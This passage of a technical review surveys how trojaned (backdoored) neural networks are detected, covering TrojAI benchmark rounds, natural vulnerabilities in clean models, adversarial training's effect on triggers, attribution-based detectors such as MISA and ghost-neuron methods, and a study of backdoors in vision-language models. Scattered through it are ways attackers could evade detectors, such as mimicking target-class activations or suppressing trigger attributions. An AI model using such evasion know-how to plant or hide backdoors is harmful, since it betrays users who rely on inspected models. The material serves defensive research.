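This weakness may not show up in a benchmark whose training and test models are very similar. Reese and colleagues note that an object-detection round with two architectures and one dataset favoured trained detectors. In a later round with more varied models, ODSCAN came first, 21.4% ahead of the next best detector.

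### How different is the trojan from the ordinary task?

*Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (Tang and Wang, 2022) offers a more general way to think about which trojans are detectable, by treating the trojan as a second task and measuring its distance from the model's ordinary task. In the paper's theory and experiments, trojans farther from the ordinary task were easier to detect. The TrojAI final report includes a theorem about what determines this distance, from Indiana University, where Tang and Wang worked.

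The theorem compares ordinary labelled data with data that also contains triggered inputs and the attacker's labels for them. It uses the total variation distance, d, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Four quantities limit d:

- Pr(B) is the share of ordinary inputs on which the trigger would work.
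- β is the weight that the trojan's data gives to triggered inputs. A β of 0.1 means one triggered copy for every ten inputs on which the trigger would work.
- κ is how many times more common those inputs are in ordinary data than their triggered versions. It is large if the trigger almost never occurs naturally.
- Δ measures how much triggered inputs and their labels differ between the two distributions. It is 1 if the attacker's labels never match the ordinary ones.

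If κβ is at least 1, the theorem states that

(β/Z − (1 − Δ)/κ)·Pr(B) ≤ d ≤ (β/Z)·Pr(B)

where Z = 1 + (β − 1/κ)·Pr(B) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In a model with ten equally common classes, the trigger of an all-to-one trojan works on the nine non-target classes, so Pr(B) is 0.9. If β is 0.1, κ is 1,000 and Δ is 1, then Z is 1.089 and both limits equal 0.1 × 0.9/1.089, so d is 0.083. If the trigger works on only one class, Pr(B) is 0.1 and d falls to 0.010. If it targets all nine classes but works on only 30% of their images, Pr(B) is 0.27 and d is 0.026. Changing Δ to 0.5 in the first case reduces the lower limit only from 0.083 to 0.082, because triggered inputs are so rare in ordinary data.

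These results fit the evidence that source-specific and unreliable trojans are harder to find. Real trojaned models also change their answers on some inputs without the trigger. The Indiana team extends the theorem by counting those inputs along with the triggered ones. However, an inspector cannot calculate d for a suspect model, because that requires knowing the trigger and how the attacker trained the model.

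The trigger's size in pixels doesn't appear in the theorem. A trojan that uses a small patch and one that uses a patch covering a quarter of the picture can be equally far from the ordinary task. In its traffic-sign tests, Neural Cleanse detected the small patch but missed the large one.

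## When do clean models look trojaned, and what does adversarial training change?

A detector can also make the opposite mistake and flag a clean model. This can happen when the model has a natural vulnerability, a weakness that acts like a trigger though nobody planted it. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports one in a clean model trained on ImageNet. A patch of 25 by 25 pixels, showing the eye and beak of a small bird called a junco, made the model classify 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos.

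Some classes differ so little that a small patch can make a clean model mistake one for the other. In one clean model from Round 2 of TrojAI, two of the signs were blue octagons with different symbols in the middle. A patch that resembled one of the symbols and was about as small as a planted trigger changed the model's answer. Neural Cleanse flagged this model, and so did ABS, a detector that uses neuron behaviour to guess the target class and then searches for a small patch. Liu and colleagues point out that detectors which measure sensitivity to perturbations have the same problem, because any small change may be enough to make a model confuse two similar classes.

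Searching for larger triggers causes more false alarms. The polygon triggers planted in Round 2 covered 85 to 3,200 pixels. When Liu and colleagues let ABS search for patches of up to 3,200 pixels, it flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models. Having few clean images also causes false alarms, because it is easy to find a pattern that fools the model on all of them. ABS had its highest false-alarm rate in Round 4, which supplied only two to five images per class.

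Natural vulnerabilities don't have to be patches. The TrojAI evaluators describe a classifier of aerial photographs that has learned to associate soccer fields with schools. It might classify a military base as a school if somebody built a soccer field there. To look for such weaknesses, the evaluators compare a model's error rates on images of one class with and without some attribute:

S = (p − p′) / √(p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′))

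Here p and p′ are the error rates on the two groups, n and n′ are the numbers of images, and p* is the error rate on both groups together. If the error rates are 20% and 10% with 1,000 images in each group, S is about 6.3. With 100 images each, S is about 2.0, because the same difference is more likely to arise by chance in a smaller sample.

In a satellite-image classifier, the score for military facilities reached a magnitude of 14.3 when the evaluators compared pictures taken between 8 and 9 in the morning with the rest. They picked the most extreme of many time windows, but a score that large is very unlikely to be chance. It could reflect something else that varies with the time of day, such as region. The evaluators had not yet tested whether detectors wrongly flag models with high scores.

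### Are trojaned models easier to fool with a patch?

The evaluators also attacked clean and trojaned models from Round 11, a later set of traffic-sign classifiers. They optimised each patch to make the model misclassify images, and to do so consistently from one image to the next. The patches came in three sizes and two positions:

| Position | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top right corner of a 256-by-256 image | 16 pixels | 32 pixels | 48 pixels |
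| On the sign, as a share of its area | 5–15% | 35–50% | 50–75% |

Small patches on the sign most closely matched the planted polygon triggers. The evaluators attacked every model five times with each kind of patch, using a new random start and a randomly chosen source class each time.

Large patches in the corner worked on nearly all models, probably because the model treated the patch as the main sign. Small patches in the corner typically worked less than 20% of the time, and small patches on the sign worked somewhat more often. The content of the patch also mattered, as small patches showing random noise or an unfamiliar sign almost never worked more than 10% of the time.

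Success rates were broadly similar for clean and trojaned models, and on average slightly lower for the trojaned ones. The main difference was that small and medium patches on the sign worked unusually well on a minority of trojaned models. Some small patches worked more than 80% of the time on trojaned models. When a planted trigger affected the chosen source class, 73% of these patches led to that trigger's target class. When no planted trigger affected the source class, 18% led to a planted target class. Most patches that reproduced a trojan's effect also looked like the real trigger, though one reproduced the effect of an image filter.

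When the evaluators removed the patches that shared a source or target class with a planted trigger, clean and trojaned models gave similar results for every kind of patch. This is strong evidence against the claim that trojaned models are more susceptible in general. The trojans made attacks easier only when the attack used the planted behaviour. An inspector should therefore look for one pair of source and target classes that is unusually easy to attack, as K-Arm does, because the average ease of attack is a poor indicator of a trojan.

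The experiment isn't conclusive for every detector. It used only patches, while Cassandra and Attack To Defend perturb the whole image. The Round 11 models had also undergone adversarial training of varying strength, which might have hidden a general difference between clean and trojaned models.

The evaluators conclude that natural vulnerabilities exist but are less severe than planted triggers, which worked almost every time. They also say that natural vulnerabilities did not appear to interfere with the programme's scores. But Round 11 was a poor test of this, because most detectors had judged nearly all of its clean models correctly.

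### Which clean models did most detectors get wrong?

For each round up to Round 12, the evaluators took the best submission from each team that had done reasonably well. They listed the clean test models that at least half of these teams got wrong. In most rounds, these were 4% to 14% of the clean models.

| Round | Clean test models | Wrongly flagged by at least half the teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 7 (14%) |
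| 2 | 72 | 2 (3%) |
| 3 | 144 | 11 (8%) |
| 4 | 144 | 6 (4%) |
| 5 | 252 | 36 (14%) |
| 11 | 108 | 1 (1%) |

Liu and colleagues write that up to 40% of the clean models in Round 2 had natural vulnerabilities that were hard to tell from trojans. The two figures are compatible. Liu and colleagues used the released models and a single detector set to find large triggers, while the evaluators counted only errors shared by many tuned detectors, and different detectors can mistake different clean models for trojaned ones.

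The evaluators then checked whether the misjudged models had anything in common. For each property, such as the architecture or the number of classes, they compared these models with 10,000 random groups of the same size. In Round 4, the only property that stood out was the size of the perturbations used in adversarial training, which tended to be larger for the misjudged models. The perturbations also tended to be larger for the misjudged models in Round 5, a set of text classifiers, but other properties stood out there too. For example, half of the misjudged models had been trained on the same one of 11 datasets.

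This is surprising if detectors flag models for being easy to fool, because adversarial training should make a clean model harder to fool. The detectors may have been responding to another effect of the training. The evaluators warn that the trends did not appear in every round, that many correctly judged models had the same properties, and that the cause needs further study. They also tested many properties separately, each at a 95% threshold, so about one in 20 would stand out by chance.

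### Comparing a trigger with the natural difference between classes

Liu and colleagues developed Ex-Ray to recognise natural triggers after another detector has found them. If a patch makes a model classify hummingbirds as juncos by adding a junco's beak, it uses a feature that already separates the two classes. A planted yellow square should depend on features that do little to separate them.

Ex-Ray makes this comparison inside the network. Let v be the activations in one layer for an image of the source class V, and u those for an image of the target class T. Ex-Ray searches for the smallest mask M, with a value between 0 and 1 for each neuron, that satisfies two conditions:

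h(M·v + (1 − M)·u) = V and h((1 − M)·v + M·u) = T

Here h is the part of the network after that layer. Under these conditions, whichever image supplies the masked neurons determines the class. Both conditions are necessary because an image can leave class V either by gaining features of T or by losing features of V.

Ex-Ray computes one mask, M₁, from clean images of the two classes. It computes a second, M₂, from images of class V with and without the trigger. It treats the trigger as natural if the masks overlap enough:

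sum(min(M₁, M₂)) > β · min(sum(M₁), sum(M₂))

For example, if the masks add up to 6 and 4 and their overlap to 3, the overlap is 75% of the smaller mask. If β is below 0.75, the trigger counts as natural. Ex-Ray also checks whether each mask can work in place of the other on at least 80% of the images, since two masks can work in the same way without sharing many neurons. If every trigger found in a model is natural, Ex-Ray declares the model clean.

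The table shows how adding Ex-Ray changed ABS's results on released TrojAI models. Liu and colleagues set ABS to allow large triggers so that it would miss few trojans and raise many false alarms.

| Models | Trojaned models caught | Clean models flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2, polygon triggers | 254 → 198 of 276 | 218 → 19 of 552 | 71% → 88% |
| Round 2, filter triggers | 260 → 204 of 276 | 293 → 32 of 552 | 63% → 87% |
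| Round 4, polygon triggers | 137 → 105 of 143 | 355 → 53 of 504 | 44% → 86% |
| Round 4, filter triggers | 331 → 242 of 361 | 376 → 46 of 504 | 53% → 81% |

In three of the four rows, ABS alone was less accurate than calling every model clean. Ex-Ray removed at least 85% of the false alarms in each row, but it also discarded about a quarter of the trojans ABS had found. With Neural Cleanse on Round 2, Ex-Ray cut false alarms from 332 to 73 and raised accuracy from 48% to 73%, but trojans caught fell from 180 to 127.

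Adding Ex-Ray to ABS is worthwhile if trojans are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models on a market are trojaned. At the rates in the first row, ABS alone would catch about nine of them and wrongly flag 391 clean models. ABS with Ex-Ray would catch about seven and wrongly flag 34.

Ex-Ray can flag clean models as trojaned and miss trojaned ones. It flagged one clean model in which two classes were so similar that almost any small change confused them, and the patch that ABS found didn't resemble the features that separated them. It missed a trojaned model whose trigger was a red polygon, because the source and target classes happened to differ in whether the sign had a red or a white border, so the trigger was classified as natural.

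An attacker who knows about Ex-Ray could exploit this second mistake. Liu and colleagues trained a trojaned model to produce similar activations for triggered images and images of the target class. At the strongest setting that still gave a usable model, ABS with Ex-Ray still detected the trojan but also flagged 65% of clean models. The attack reduced the trojaned model's accuracy from 89% to 82%.

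An attacker can exploit a natural vulnerability as well as a trojan, but the difference still matters, partly because the two need different repairs. Liu and colleagues retrained five clean and five trojaned models to ignore the triggers that a detector had found, then searched for triggers again. The average size of the smallest trigger rose from 19 to 97 in the trojaned models, but only from 26 to 60 in the clean ones. Natural vulnerabilities were harder to remove because they depend on features the model needs for its ordinary task.

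### Can a trojaned model also resist adversarial attacks?

Adversarial training could defeat susceptibility-based detectors by making a trojaned model hard to fool. Sikka and colleagues give this as a reason not to rely on them. It replaces the usual training loss with the worst loss that an allowed change to each image can cause:

Σ max ℓ(f(x′), y), where x′ ranges over the allowed changes to x

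Adversarial training can conflict with planting a trojan. Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to a picture of a stop sign and labels it as a speed limit sign. If the trigger is small enough to count as an allowed change, adversarial training requires the model to answer "stop" for the same picture. If the trigger is larger than adversarial training allows for, the model can satisfy both requirements.

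To test whether an attacker could evade Attack To Defend through adversarial training, Fares and Nandakumar trained a model on clean, triggered and adversarially perturbed images together. The trigger's success rate fell substantially. They conclude that an attacker cannot keep a trojan effective while making the model resistant to adversarial attack, because the two kinds of training push images in opposite directions.

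An earlier experiment shows that this conclusion is too general. In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) trained models with a clean-label trojan, whose trigger was a small sticker in the corner of correctly labelled images. Adversarial training made the trigger work much more often.

| Dataset | Trigger success, ordinary training | Trigger success, adversarial training | Accuracy under PGD attack, adversarial training |
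|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 17.2% | 67.2% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.1% | 99.9% | 48.9% |
| ImageNet | 3.9% | 65.4% | 18.4% |

With ordinary training, accuracy under attack was close to zero on all three datasets. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model had an almost perfect trojan but was much more resistant to attack. It lost 38% of its accuracy under attack, while the ordinary model lost all of its accuracy. However, it was less accurate on clean images, at 79.3% compared with 90% for the ordinary model.

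Weng and colleagues suggest that adversarially trained models ignore fragile features and rely on strong, visible ones. A sticker that always appears with one class is strong and visible. The paper's NeurIPS meta-review (2020) favoured this narrower explanation over a general trade-off between two kinds of robustness. The correct labels probably matter too. The sticker appears only on images that really belong to the target class, so the model is never trained to give two different answers for the same picture.

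### Why do the studies disagree?

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* that the effect of adversarial training depends on which input changes it allows. They confirmed that, for a clean-label patch on CIFAR-10, the trigger's success rate rose with the L∞ limit up to 12/255. At 16/255 the success rate fell to nearly zero, but accuracy on clean images also fell, to about 70%.

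Adversarial training worked much better when it moved pixels instead of changing their values. This distorts a patch, and even a slight movement reduced the trigger's success to nearly zero while accuracy stayed at about 85%. Moving pixels did not work on a blended trigger, but changing their values within a small L∞ limit of 4/255 did. Either method removed warped triggers.

Training that combined both kinds of change lowered the average success rate of seven CIFAR-10 attacks, including patches on mislabelled images, from 97% to 2.4%. Accuracy on clean images fell from 94% to 82%. Random changes protected the model far less than adversarial ones that reduced accuracy by about the same amount. Gao and colleagues found in their 2023 journal version that moving pixels also removed most patch trojans planted with wrong labels, but not when 10% of the training data was poisoned.

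Adversarial training can remove a trigger even when the trigger changes pixels by more than the training limit. In the 2023 experiments, the blended trigger could change a pixel by up to a tenth of its range, or about 25/255, yet training with a limit of 4/255 removed it. The conflict between labels therefore explains only part of the effect.

Other results also differ on whether adversarial training weakens trojans. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) reports that PGD training cut a trigger's success rate from 100% to at most 5%. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) describes a trojan that adversarial training did not weaken, although the training did make the model more resistant to ordinary attacks. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) summarises earlier experiments as showing that robust models may become more vulnerable to trojans, but this is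 true only for some combinations of trigger, labels and allowed changes. A claim that adversarial training strengthens or removes trojans therefore needs to specify all three.

### What happened in Round 3 of TrojAI?

The TrojAI team trained hundreds of accurate Round 3 models that had both a trojan and adversarial training, so the two are compatible in practice. The adversarial training was fairly mild, with small perturbations in a minority of the batches. A coloured polygon or an Instagram filter can change pixels by much more than the training perturbations were allowed to, so most of these triggers were well outside that limit.

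According to Liu and colleagues, IARPA added adversarial training to move the classes further apart and suppress natural triggers. The training seems to have helped somewhat, because when ABS searched for triggers of the same size, it raised fewer false alarms in Round 3 than in Round 2, though still many.

The same effect may explain an apparent contradiction. Sikka and colleagues warn that adversarial training can reduce susceptibility, yet they found that Cassandra did better on Round 3 than on Round 2. They guess that the training made universal attacks more likely to use the trojan's shortcut.

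The earlier linear model shows how both statements can be true. An L∞ attack needed to change each pixel by 0.2 to fool the clean model, but only by 0.143 to fool the one with trojan A. Suppose adversarial training halves the weights of the ordinary pixels, keeps the margin at 2 and leaves the trigger's weights unchanged because the trojan depends on them. The attack now needs a change of 2/5, or 0.4, per pixel to fool the clean model and 2/(5 + 4), or 0.22, to fool the trojaned one.

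The trojaned model is now harder to fool than the original clean one, so a threshold set on ordinary models would classify it as clean. But the gap between the trojaned model and a clean model trained in the same way has grown from 29% to 44%. Cassandra can use this gap because its classifier is trained on other models from the same round. Attack To Defend uses a fixed threshold, so an inspector would have to choose a new one using clean models with the same adversarial training, but a buyer may not know what training the seller used.

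Some experimental evidence suggests that adversarial training exposes a trojan. Weng and colleagues used Neural Cleanse to find and remove a complex watermark trigger from CIFAR-10 models. Afterwards, the trigger still worked 39% of the time on a model with ordinary training but only 1% of the time on an adversarially trained one. However, the first model had a trojan planted with wrong labels and the second had a clean-label trojan, so adversarial training may not account for the whole difference.

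In contrast, two methods that use activations to find poisoned training images worked less well after adversarial training. For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, poisoned images made up 50%, 10% or 5% of the target class. The images that the methods removed contained about the same share of poisoned ones in each case, so the methods did no better than picking images from that class at random.

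## How do detectors that read attributions work, and what do they assume?

An attribution is a score for how much an input feature or neuron contributed to a model's output. Detectors can use these scores to look for a trojan's shortcut without relying on an adversarial attack. This has worked well on some models, but it depends on several assumptions about the trojan, some of which also limit trigger inversion.

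### Two ways to compute an attribution

The simplest method multiplies a feature's value by the gradient of the output with respect to that feature. Researchers call it gradient-times-input for pixels and gradient-times-activation for neurons. It is exact for a linear model. If the output is 3x₁ + x₂ and the input is (2, 1), the first feature contributes 6 and the second contributes 1.

In a neural network the method can fail, because a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes near the current input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give this example:

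f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Suppose the output of a network that uses ReLU rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient-times-input attributes none of the output to x, even though changing x to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution is integrated gradients. It starts from a baseline x′, such as a black image, and averages the gradient along the straight line from there to the actual input:

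IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The average is 0.5, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the full change in the output. The attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, the method takes 20 to 300 gradient computations per input.

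The result depends on the baseline. If the baseline in the example were 1 instead of 0, the attribution would be 0, because f(1) and f(2) are equal. Reasonable methods can disagree even with the same baseline. For min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while a method based on Shapley values from economics splits it equally between x₁ and x₂. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that integrated gradients is the only method of its type with certain desirable properties, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs only consider a type of method chosen in advance. A detector that uses attributions therefore depends on the choice of baseline and method.

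### Exciting the suspicious neurons

The detector by Sikka and colleagues works on the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores. It calculates what they call counterfactual attributions, which measure how much each neuron contributes to a class that the model did not choose. The procedure has four steps:

1. For a class k, compute each neuron's contribution to k on clean images from other classes, average it over the images, and rank the neurons.
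2. Excite the neurons in that order, setting each to twice the highest activation in the layer, and record the model's accuracy on clean images as more neurons are excited.
3. Repeat this for every class, which gives one accuracy curve per class.
4. Give the curves to a classifier trained on models known to be clean or trojaned.

Suppose four neurons have activations of 2, 1, 0.4 and 1 on a picture of a stop sign, and their weights for "speed limit" are 0.2, 0.5, 3 and −1. Each neuron's contribution is its activation times its weight, so the contributions are 0.4, 0.5, 1.2 and −1, which add up to a "speed limit" score of 1.1. The third neuron ranks first although it is barely active, because its weight is so large. Suppose also that the "stop" score is 5 and doesn't depend on the third neuron. Exciting that neuron to 4, twice the highest activation of the four, raises the "speed limit" score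 to 11.9, and the model answers "speed limit" instead of "stop". If the neuron's weight were 0.5 instead of 3, exciting it would add only 1.8 points, and the model would still answer "stop".

Accuracy should therefore fall sharply in a trojaned model after a few neurons are excited, and more gradually in a clean one. Sikka and colleagues call the neurons that cause the sharp drop "ghost neurons".

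The ranking works only if the ghost neurons are at least slightly active on clean images. A neuron with an activation of 0 gets a contribution of 0 whatever its weight, so it would not rank highly. Sikka and colleagues argue that ghost neurons respond both to the trigger and to ordinary features of some classes. They show this in one trojaned model, where the neurons with high attributions on triggered images also had high attributions on clean ones. An attacker who could keep the ghost neurons inactive on clean images might prevent them from ranking highly.

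The final classifier has to handle models with different numbers of classes. It summarises each curve with a small convolutional network or a transformer, then keeps the highest value of each summary feature across the classes, so their order and number don't matter. One unusual curve can be enough to change the result.

*NeuronInspect* (Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava, 2019) used explanation methods to detect trojaned models before Sikka and colleagues did, although the latter describe their work as the first to connect the two. It computes heatmaps that explain a model's outputs and measures how sparse, smooth and persistent they are. Huang and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits and German traffic signs. Sikka and colleagues added the step of exciting the neurons and measuring the drop in accuracy.

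### Does a reliable trigger concentrate attribution?

Sikka and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why a trojan should depend on few neurons. An attacker wants the trigger to work even if it changes slightly, and according to the theorem, training for this concentrates the attributions in a small set of features that encode the trigger.

The proof considers two classes, labelled c = 1 and c = −1, and only the weights of the last layer. It treats these weights as the attributions. Let zᵢ be the activation of neuron i and wᵢ its weight. Let δ be the largest change in an activation that a small change to the trigger can cause. If training always prepares for the worst such change, the expected update to a weight in one step is

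Δᵢ = E[g′ · (c·zᵢ − sign(wᵢ)·δ)]

where g′ is the slope of the loss and is never negative. The second term always pushes the weight towards zero, so a weight survives only if its neuron supports the right answer by more than δ. Suppose δ is 0.2, g′ is 1, and two neurons with positive weights have c·zᵢ equal to 0.5 and 0.1. The first weight grows by 0.3 and the second shrinks by 0.1. Over many steps, the weak neuron would lose its influence.

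This argument gives a sensible reason to expect concentration, but it is narrower than the theorem's wording suggests. It covers one update of one layer and treats the activations as fixed, although training the earlier layers changes them. It also assumes adversarial training against the worst small change to each triggered image, which ordinary data poisoning does not involve. The models in Rounds 1 and 2 of TrojAI had no adversarial training.

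A more serious problem is that the same equation applies to clean models. In *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018) had already proved a result of this form for one-layer networks without a trojan. They found that adversarial training shrinks the weights of weak features more than ordinary training does, which leads to sparse attributions. They expected that extending the proof to deep networks would be quite difficult and did not do so, but they observed the same effect in convolutional networks trained on images of digits and clothing.

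A clean model with adversarial training should therefore also rely on few features. A detector works only if a trojaned model's attributions are more concentrated than those of a clean model trained in the same way. The theorem does not imply this difference, so the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

### Which trojans does the detector find?

Sikka and colleagues tested the detector on 810 digit classifiers and the released models from the first three TrojAI rounds. They trained the final classifier on 80% of each set, used 10% to choose settings and tested on the remaining 10%. These are the average AUCs over five random splits, for the version that reads the curves with a transformer:

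| Attribution method | Digits | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Gradient-times-activation | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.66 |

The simpler method did slightly better everywhere except on the adversarially trained models of Round 3. Sikka and colleagues believe that adversarial training makes the simpler method less able to find the ghost neurons. This explanation is incomplete, because the class scores are usually a linear function of the penultimate layer. In that case, with a baseline of zero, both methods multiply each activation by its weight and give identical attributions. The attributions can differ if the detector uses the class's probability instead of its score, or another baseline. Some of the gap may also be chance, since the two Round 3 results had standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.03 across the splits.

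In the abstract of their 2023 revision, Sikka and colleagues report results on four TrojAI benchmarks and a gain of 5.8 percentage points over detectors based on adversarial attacks, down from about 10 in the original.

Detection performance varies widely between kinds of trojan, which the averages don't show. Sikka and colleagues divided the Round 2 models into groups and measured the AUC of the convolutional version of the classifier within each group. Its AUC on the whole round was 0.73.

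| Property of the trojan | Group | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Polygon | 0.83 |
| | Instagram filter | 0.65 |
| Source classes | One | 0.55 |
| | Two | 0.63 |
| | All | 0.95 |
| Share of training data poisoned | 29% or more | 0.78 |
| | Less than 29% | 0.62 |

The number of source classes affects the detector's performance most. It is excellent when the trigger works on every class and barely better than guessing when the trigger works on one. Sikka and colleagues say the shortcut is easier to see when more classes are poisoned. How the detector measures accuracy may also contribute. In a model with 25 equally common classes, a trojan with one source class directly affects only 4% of the clean images. If exciting its neurons changes the answers only on those images, accuracy falls by at most four percentage points. An all-to-one trojan could change the answers on 96% of the images. Although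 the detector never searches for a trigger, it relies almost as heavily as Neural Cleanse on the trigger affecting many classes.

Sikka and colleagues found the neurons for filter triggers harder to locate than those for polygons, which suggests that filter triggers are less likely to depend on a few neurons. A filter changes the whole picture, while a polygon covers only part of it. The poisoning result is also a concern, because attackers can plant trojans by poisoning far less than 29% of the data.

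Architecture made less difference. On Round 1, the AUC was 0.95 for Inception networks, 0.92 for ResNets, 0.86 for DenseNets and 0.88 for a mixture of all three.

The detector therefore assumes three things about the trojan. First, the trojan must still work when the trigger changes slightly, since the argument for concentrated attributions doesn't cover trojans that respond only to the exact patch. Second, the trojan must depend on a few neurons in the penultimate layer, although an attacker could try to spread it over many. Third, those neurons must also respond to clean images.

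The inspector needs the weights, some clean images, and also labelled models, which are used to decide how steep a fall in accuracy is suspicious. For Round 2, the classifier was trained on about 880 labelled models.

### Checking one input at a time

An attribution is much more informative if the trigger is present. *MISA* (Kiourti, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses this to screen inputs while a model is running. It calls the set of attributions for one input an attribution map, and defines a misattribution as a map that does not fit the distribution of maps from clean images. A small patch that determines the model's answer should receive very high attributions in a place where clean images have low ones.

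MISA first computes the attribution map for the class the model predicted. It then passes the map to a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which has learned a boundary around clean maps and flags any map outside it. If the SVM flags the map, MISA extracts a candidate trigger by keeping the features whose attributions are more than two standard deviations above the mean. It copies these features into 100 clean images from other classes and reports a trojan if the model then assigns at least half of the images to the originally predicted class.

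The detector starts with the pixels, then repeats the procedure on the activations of later layers until it finds a trojan or runs out of layers. Kiourti and colleagues tested it on about 400 trojaned models, trained on digits, clothing, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. The table shows the percentages of triggered images it caught and of clean images it wrongly flagged.

| Trigger | Caught, pixels | Caught, inner layers | False alarms, pixels | False alarms, inner layers |
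|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-by-3 patch | 93.6 | 99.4 | 2.9 | 12.1 |
| 8-by-8 patch | 74.3 | 94.0 | 2.2 | 13.1 |
| Patch in the centre | 68.1 | 89.1 | 2.9 | 13.7 |
| Random noise | 85.4 | 89.3 | 5.3 | 21.6 |
| Instagram filter | 0.3 | 94.0 | 0.6 | 15.4 |
| Smooth pattern over the image | 0.0 | 98.8 | 0.0 | 9.3 |

Pixel attributions work well for detecting small patches but almost completely fail to detect filters and smooth patterns. These triggers are spread across the image, so copying the most important pixels to another image doesn't copy the trojan's effect. Inside the network, however, a filter's effect can be concentrated in a few activations, which MISA can copy.

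Detection depends heavily on which layer the attributions come from. In a test on 23 traffic-sign models, attributions from layer 12 caught 98.9% of triggered images and those from layer 20 caught 0.2%. Using many layers avoids having to choose one, but each layer can add false alarms.

Pixel attributions are unreliable even when the trigger is in the picture. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) tested a range of attribution methods on 100 images with trojan patches. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and measures how the output changes, consistently highlighted the patch better than a simple edge detector.

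### How much does the attribution contribute?

MISA reached an AUC of 0.96. At the default threshold, it caught 97% of images with fixed triggers and wrongly flagged 15.5% of clean ones. STRIP, which superimposes other images on the input, caught between 26% and 88% depending on the dataset but had at most 3% false alarms. MISA's higher detection rate therefore came with more false alarms, but Kiourti and colleagues found that STRIP still caught fewer triggers when they allowed it more false alarms.

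MISA's results suggest that an abnormal attribution map is weak evidence of a trigger. Kiourti and colleagues let the SVM treat up to 70% of the clean training maps as outliers, and it flagged about 71% of clean test images. Copying the candidate trigger into other images removed most of these false alarms. When they dropped the SVM and applied the copying step to every image, the detector caught 99.4% of triggered images with 19.1% false alarms, compared with 97.8% and 12.7% for the full method on the same 23 models.

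The attributions still matter because they determine what MISA copies. On a model with a square trigger, switching to Grad-CAM, a coarser attribution method, reduced the share of triggered images caught from 100% to 70.7%. But detection ultimately depends on whether the copied features change the model's answer on other images, so MISA is more like trigger inversion than its name suggests. Its search is much easier than trigger inversion's because it can start from an image that already contains the trigger.

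The copying step also makes the familiar assumption that a trigger works on images from any class. In a ten-class model whose trojan has one source class, only about 11 of the 100 test images would come from that class. If the trigger changes the model's predictions for only those images, MISA will label the input clean. Kiourti and colleagues considered only triggers intended to work on any image, so their results don't show how often this would happen.

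MISA is also slow, taking about 91 times as long as an ordinary prediction, or 93 to 290 milliseconds per image in the tests, while STRIP takes 1.32 times as long. Kiourti and colleagues describe the set of clean images the defender needs as small, but they trained each SVM on at least 8,000 attribution maps. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tests another attribution method on seven kinds of trojan, and also requires that the model was not trained on the clean data. A buyer who gets the images from the seller cannot easily check whether the model was trained on them.

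An attacker who controls training could add a penalty for high attributions on the trigger. Kiourti and colleagues did not test this attack, but they argue that it would slow training drastically and probably weaken the trojan, and that the copying step would still catch a trigger that works.

Attribution can also help after another detector has raised an alarm. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) studies trojans built into the structure of models that process pictures and text. It uses a detector based on the models' internal states to flag suspicious inputs, then uses attribution to find the word responsible. Attribution ranked the trigger word first in 499 of 500 cases for Qwen3-VL and in 94% of cases for an image-retrieval model. An inspector who knows the word can test it on other inputs, which gives much stronger evidence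 than an alarm alone.

### Malware detectors and reinforcement-learning agents

The TrojAI programme applied attributions to models that do not classify images. Reese and colleagues describe a detector built by a Boston University team that included two of MISA's designers. The detector computes attributions either by multiplying each input feature by the gradient of the loss or by using integrated gradients. It then trains a classifier to distinguish the attribution maps of known clean models from those of known trojaned models. In a round of models that detect malware in PDF files, it reached an AUC of up to 0.99.

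That result doesn't establish that attributions were needed, because another team in the same round also reached 0.99 using simple statistics of the models' weights, such as their mean and spread, without running the models. The networks were small, and Reese and colleagues argue that a trojan is harder to hide in a small network.

SRI International, where most of Sikka and colleagues worked, built a detector for reinforcement-learning agents, which learn to choose actions that earn rewards. The agents in this round moved through a simulated world containing lava. For each of a set of ordinary situations without a trigger, the detector computes the Jacobian, a table of derivatives showing how a small change in each part of the agent's observation would alter two things:

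- the score of each possible action
- the agent's estimate of how much reward to expect.

A classifier trained on known agents takes as input these tables and a measure of how uncertain the agent is about its next action. It does not use the order of the situations.

The detector assumes that a trojan distorts what the agent has learned about good and bad outcomes, and that traces of this distortion remain when the trigger is absent. In an example from the report, a clean agent had negative attributions for moving into the lava, while a trojaned agent had none. The detector reached an AUC of 0.99 on the first set of agents and 0.98 on a second set with randomised worlds, without being adjusted for the new worlds. Two detectors that read only the weights reached 0.99 and 1.00 on the first set but 0.95 and 0.89 on the second, so the Jacobians may transfer better when the environment varies.

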